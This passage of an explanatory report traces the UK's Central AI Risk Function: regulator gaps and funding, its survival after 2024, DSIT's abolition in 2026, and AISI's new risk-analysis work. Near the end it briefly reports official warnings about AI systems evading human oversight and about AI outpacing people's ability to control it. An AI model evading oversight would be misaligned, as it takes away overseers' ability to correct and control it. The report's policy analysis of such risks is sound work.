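Other bodies with the necessary powers would take most of the action. Ofcom can instruct phone companies to block numbers used for fraud. It also oversees online platforms' duties to deal with illegal content, which could include adverts and messages linked to the scam. The FCA could look for fake investment websites connected to the calls. It already uses machine learning to find scam sites, which helped it increase its warnings about firms from 1,410 in 2021 to 1,882 in 2022. The ICO might investigate if someone had misused personal recordings, and the police could pursue the criminals.

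All this might reduce the number of victims without changing the model. If the developer was abroad and refused to improve its safeguards, it is unclear whether any UK regulator could force it to. CAIRF could report the gap to ministers, who would have to decide whether to negotiate with the company or change the law.

### Too little money or too little power

Parliament was at first fairly positive about the centre's role. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, welcomed the government's plan to review gaps in regulators' powers, according to WiredGov's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step towards addressing AI governance*. He thought any gaps might require new laws, but told PoliticsHome that the central function seemed "designed to keep on top of that".

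His committee was more demanding in its May 2024 report. It largely agreed with the government's approach, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' powers fell short, Computer Weekly reported. It also asked for quarterly reviews of how well regulation was working and more money for regulators, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. It called the £10 million "clearly insufficient", especially compared with the UK revenues of leading AI developers.

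That February, DSIT had presented the £10 million as a way to "jumpstart" regulators' work, and argued that voluntary principles would let the government adapt as it learned more. Michelle Donelan said the approach had made the UK a world leader in both AI safety and AI development. The government's case for delaying legislation is reasonable, but its defence of the funding is weaker, because a voluntary system depends even more on regulators having enough skilled staff.

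Regulators also told a parliamentary committee that their main problem was a lack of capacity and resources rather than legal powers, and that much of their enforcement was therefore reactive, Computer Weekly reported. One witness asked the government to fund regulators to work together so that they could respond quickly to gaps. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s legislative strategy for AI right* argues that many regulators lack powers as well as resources and expertise, and that the most advanced models may need a more centralised approach.

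Both views are plausible because they fit different risks. When a bank or employer misuses AI, a regulator often has the power to act but may lack the staff to investigate, so more money would help. It would help much less with a dangerous general-purpose model, because Ofcom, the ICO and the equality regulator have no power to approve or refuse new AI products. Ministers could tell from a good central assessment which problem they faced.

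DSIT had given CAIRF the job of evaluating whether regulators' interventions worked, so the team could help settle disputes like the one over AI in finance. When the House of Commons Treasury Committee examined the subject, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, said that the existing framework offered enough protection, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. The committee disagreed and criticised the regulators' "wait and see" approach. The law firm HFW was more sympathetic to the regulators, arguing in *AI in financial services* that existing consumer protection rules could deal with some of the committee's concerns, such as AI-personalised products that exclude disadvantaged customers. CAIRF does not appear to have published any evaluation of regulators' interventions.

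## What happened after the 2024 election and the abolition of DSIT

The evidence that CAIRF existed is good up to early 2025 and weaker after that. The government does not appear to have announced that the team had closed, moved or changed its name. The main sources are ministers' answers, two job advertisements and the papers on the reorganisation that abolished its parent department.

### Labour kept the team

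Labour won the July 2024 election and left CAIRF in place. Feryal Clark described the team to MPs in September, and Lord Vallance described it to the Lords in December. Their answers, both on Parallel Parliament, use the same words to introduce CAIRF, so officials probably supplied a standard text, and the December answer adds little independent evidence. But both ministers wrote about CAIRF in the present tense, and a Labour government had no obvious reason to keep a Conservative project in name only.

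The government mentioned CAIRF again on 10 January 2025, in its reply to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, whose MPs had criticised the £10 million for regulators. The committee published the reply as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), a summary by SCL, a society of technology lawyers, describes CAIRF's job as working with AISI and helping government departments reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks. The white paper had been mostly about helping regulators, so the team's attention may have moved towards departments, though one line in a summary is thin evidence for that.

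### The promised law and the turn to growth

In the same reply, ministers agreed that the UK needed an AI-specific law. They promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. The consultation would cover how to decide which models the rules applied to, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Such rules could have closed some of the gaps that CAIRF could only report.

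The government also planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. SCL mentions no similar plan for CAIRF, which would have remained an ordinary team that ministers could close or merge without asking Parliament.

The law was not passed. In July 2025 a minister told the Lords that the consultation was still "in the process of being developed", according to Westminster Brief. In September 2026 Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That is a much looser commitment than the one from January 2025. Two months later, the committee listed ten gaps, which still included the lack of statutory powers to access models and to stop dangerous ones.

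The government was also putting more emphasis on adopting AI. On 13 January 2025, three days after the reply that named CAIRF, it published its response to proposals for expanding the use of AI. The Prime Minister's foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and promised that it would "turbocharge" the government's whole programme. CAIRF depended on persuading other departments, which is harder when ministers are telling those departments to adopt AI faster, though the foreword doesn't show that anyone took staff or money away from risk work.

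When ministers discussed AI risk, they talked mostly about security. In July 2025, asked about raising awareness of AI's dangers, Clark began by saying that the government was "hugely optimistic", according to Parallel Parliament. Clark then described the three pillars of the AI work in the National Security Strategy: building national capacity, speeding up adoption in key sectors, and understanding the risks to national security. CAIRF's remit was much wider than the third pillar and included, for instance, biased decisions, which rarely threaten national security.

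### New risk analysts inside AISI

In early 2026 AISI was hiring for work that looks a lot like CAIRF's. Its advertisement for an *AI Risk Analysis Lead*, online by February, describes a Risk Assessment Team with two objectives. The team would keep officials informed about emerging AI risks, partly by answering their queries, and produce a "Quarterly AI Risk Product" tracking those risks and their impact and likelihood. The work can't have been far along, because the successful candidate would design the product and build the team, which would have a leader and up to three analysts.

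By May the AI Security Institute (AISI) was also advertising a more senior post, *Head of AISI Insights*, in charge of three teams: one for rapid reports on AI trends, one for risk analysis, and one for assessments that combine all available sources, as intelligence agencies do. The duties included "owning and developing AISI's cross-HMG AI Risk Matrix", which was for every department of His Majesty's Government (HMG).

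AISI wanted the matrix to become a "cornerstone product" for AI policy, which suggests that some version existed but that policymakers did not yet rely on it. The advertisement does not describe the matrix, but a risk matrix is usually a grid that plots likelihood against impact. This one may have been a separate document or the quarterly product under a new name.

As described, these jobs overlap heavily with CAIRF's. In both, officials look for AI risks, estimate how likely and serious they are, and brief the rest of government. One difference is the range of risks. AISI said in its February advertisement that it focuses on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control. The AI Risk Register also covered risks to the economy and society. For example, recruitment software that turns away older applicants would fit on the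 register but probably not in AISI's matrix.

The other difference is that CAIRF was supposed to identify an owner for each risk on its list. Neither advertisement gives AISI's analysts this task, or the task of finding risks that fall between regulators. Job advertisements leave things out, so AISI may have planned to do both. But if the advertisements are a fair guide, AISI was building up CAIRF's analytical work without also settling who was responsible for each risk.

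AISI's products are also unlikely to be more open than the register. Both posts required developed vetting, a security clearance for people who regularly see top secret material.

### No record of a merger

There is no known public record of CAIRF's staff or its register moving to AISI, though some evidence could suggest that AISI absorbed CAIRF. Both were part of DSIT and their products looked alike. When an MP asked DSIT in February 2026 whether risk modelling for "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced systems, was adequate, Narayan's reply in March, on Parallel Parliament, pointed to AISI.

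On 25 February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament, Dan Jarvis told MPs in the present tense what "DSIT's AI risk register" covered. This is the latest known statement by a minister that the register was in use. AISI's quarterly product was still being planned, so the two were separate, at least that month. Jarvis's phrase does not show whether AISI or another part of DSIT kept the register, because AISI belonged to DSIT.

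AISI also said in the February advertisement that its Risk Assessment Team worked closely with "DSIT policy teams". CAIRF may have been one of them, in which case AISI's analysts might have been supplying evidence for the register rather than replacing it. Alternatively, AISI may have taken over the register in the spring and renamed it the AI Risk Matrix. That would explain why the matrix had suddenly appeared by May, but nothing on the record confirms it.

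### The abolition of DSIT

On 22 July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out the main moves. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates government, took over responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI. The Government Digital Service, which publishes the AI Risk Management Toolkit, went to an enlarged culture department. Science and innovation went to the business department.

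Burnham also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI. It is separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, which became AISI. Its task was to drive the government's overall AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities" for growth, prosperity and public services. The Cabinet Office's description of this task did not mention risk. In September, however, the Taskforce gained a security adviser, Jade Leung, who also became Vice-Chair of AISI (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

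The July fact sheet does not mention CAIRF, but a short summary of changes across the whole of government would not normally list a small team.

The Institute for Government criticised the decision to abolish DSIT, arguing that the department had been a rare example of a reorganisation with a clear logic because it brought related policy areas together. CAIRF had benefited from this. Until July, its officials could ask colleagues in their own department for both AISI's test results and the risk logs that departments had sent to the Government Digital Service. Afterwards, AISI and the Government Digital Service answered to different ministers.

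The new arrangement also has possible advantages. The Cabinet Office already helps produce the government's other risk assessments and has more influence over departments than DSIT had. If CAIRF moved there, it may have found it easier to get risk owners to act.

### The September letter and the toolkit

The government gave more detail in a letter to the Commons Science and Technology Committee on 8 September 2026. Its signatories were Louise Haigh, Jonathan Reynolds and Lisa Nandy, the ministers in charge of the three departments that took on most of DSIT's work. The UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists the letter among the committee's correspondence.

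*Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that AI policy had been split between several parts of government. Reynolds's business department took AI growth, investment and infrastructure, while Nandy's culture department took cyber security and oversight of the technology sector. The Prime Minister's office and the Treasury would share a new AI Economics Institute. Narayan, who now attended Cabinet, would work for both the Prime Minister's office and the business department. Lord Vallance, who had explained CAIRF and its register to the Lords less than two years earlier, chaired the AI Taskforce.

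Koopman's breakdown does not show where CAIRF went. The Cabinet Office would be the obvious place if the government counted risk assessment as part of AI strategy. But CAIRF also worked with regulators, which could be a reason to put it under Nandy, who oversees the technology sector.

CAIRF may also have been waiting to be assigned to a new department. The ministers admitted that a "small number of policy areas" had not yet been assigned, and some staff were still waiting to hear where they would work. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reported that the government expected to finish the arrangements by the end of September. Public reports do not establish whether CAIRF was one of these areas, and no later announcement of where it was moved is known.

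On the day the ministers signed their letter, seven weeks after DSIT was abolished, the Government Digital Service published its toolkit, in which it asks departments to share their risk logs with DSIT's CAIRF team. This is weak evidence that the team was still working, because the Government Digital Service had put the same request online by 22 May, while DSIT still existed, in *Purpose of the Toolkit*. Both versions get the team's name wrong in the same way. The Government Digital Service seems to have reused the sentence without checking whether the department still existed, so it may not have checked on the team either.

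An outdated page doesn't show that CAIRF had closed. On 30 November, four months after AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT, even though AISI was busier than ever. The May version of the toolkit is slightly better evidence, since it suggests that the Government Digital Service thought CAIRF was active in the spring of 2026, or at least when it wrote the text.

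### Who does the work now

By the end of 2026, ministers were giving other bodies much of the work they had once described as CAIRF's, especially work on security.

On 12 October the government announced measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). AISI was testing the latest generation of models and working out with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyberattacks, how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Ministers were considering whether to strengthen the cyber security bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. The AI Taskforce was leading the wider work.

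Some of this went beyond anything CAIRF is known to have done. For instance, officials in two pilots had used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems.

AISI's directors wrote directly to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and AISI published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read out two passages to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister, and Byrne (2026) published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, though they were highly uncertain how far it would go. They also believed, with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's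 ability to oversee and control it.

The letter also contained the kind of measurement a risk register needs, AISI's tracking of the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that AISI had estimated this length was doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved even faster. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, and doubling every five months multiplies it by more than five. At the faster rate, an entry that relied on year-old tests would badly understate what attackers could do, while one updated every quarter would be about 50% behind at worst. This is a good argument for a quarterly product like the one AISI had planned.

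Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter a day after receiving it. The public could therefore read a central assessment of AI risk within a day, after the government had kept the register private for three years. But the letter is only four pages long, and the passages that Burnham read out concern AI development and human control, so it does not replace a list of risks across the economy.

In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair. AISI would draft international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. After a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham thought AI tools had probably made possible, he ordered an investigation and asked the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences.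 The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. CAIRF had no stated role in these measures.

The rest of CAIRF's remit has no clear successor. Judging by its name, the AI Economics Institute may study effects on jobs. It is less clear who in central government now looks for biased or unfair uses of AI that fall between regulators. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* found that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", and that the resulting gaps would leave some people without redress. The central functions were supposed to prevent such gaps. The committee called for an AI Bill and a new regulator, the option the government had turned down in 2023.

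The new Cabinet committee could decide which department should own a disputed risk, and a decision from the Prime Minister would carry far more weight than a request from CAIRF. But officials would first have to notice the dispute and bring it to the committee, and the government has not said who will do that.
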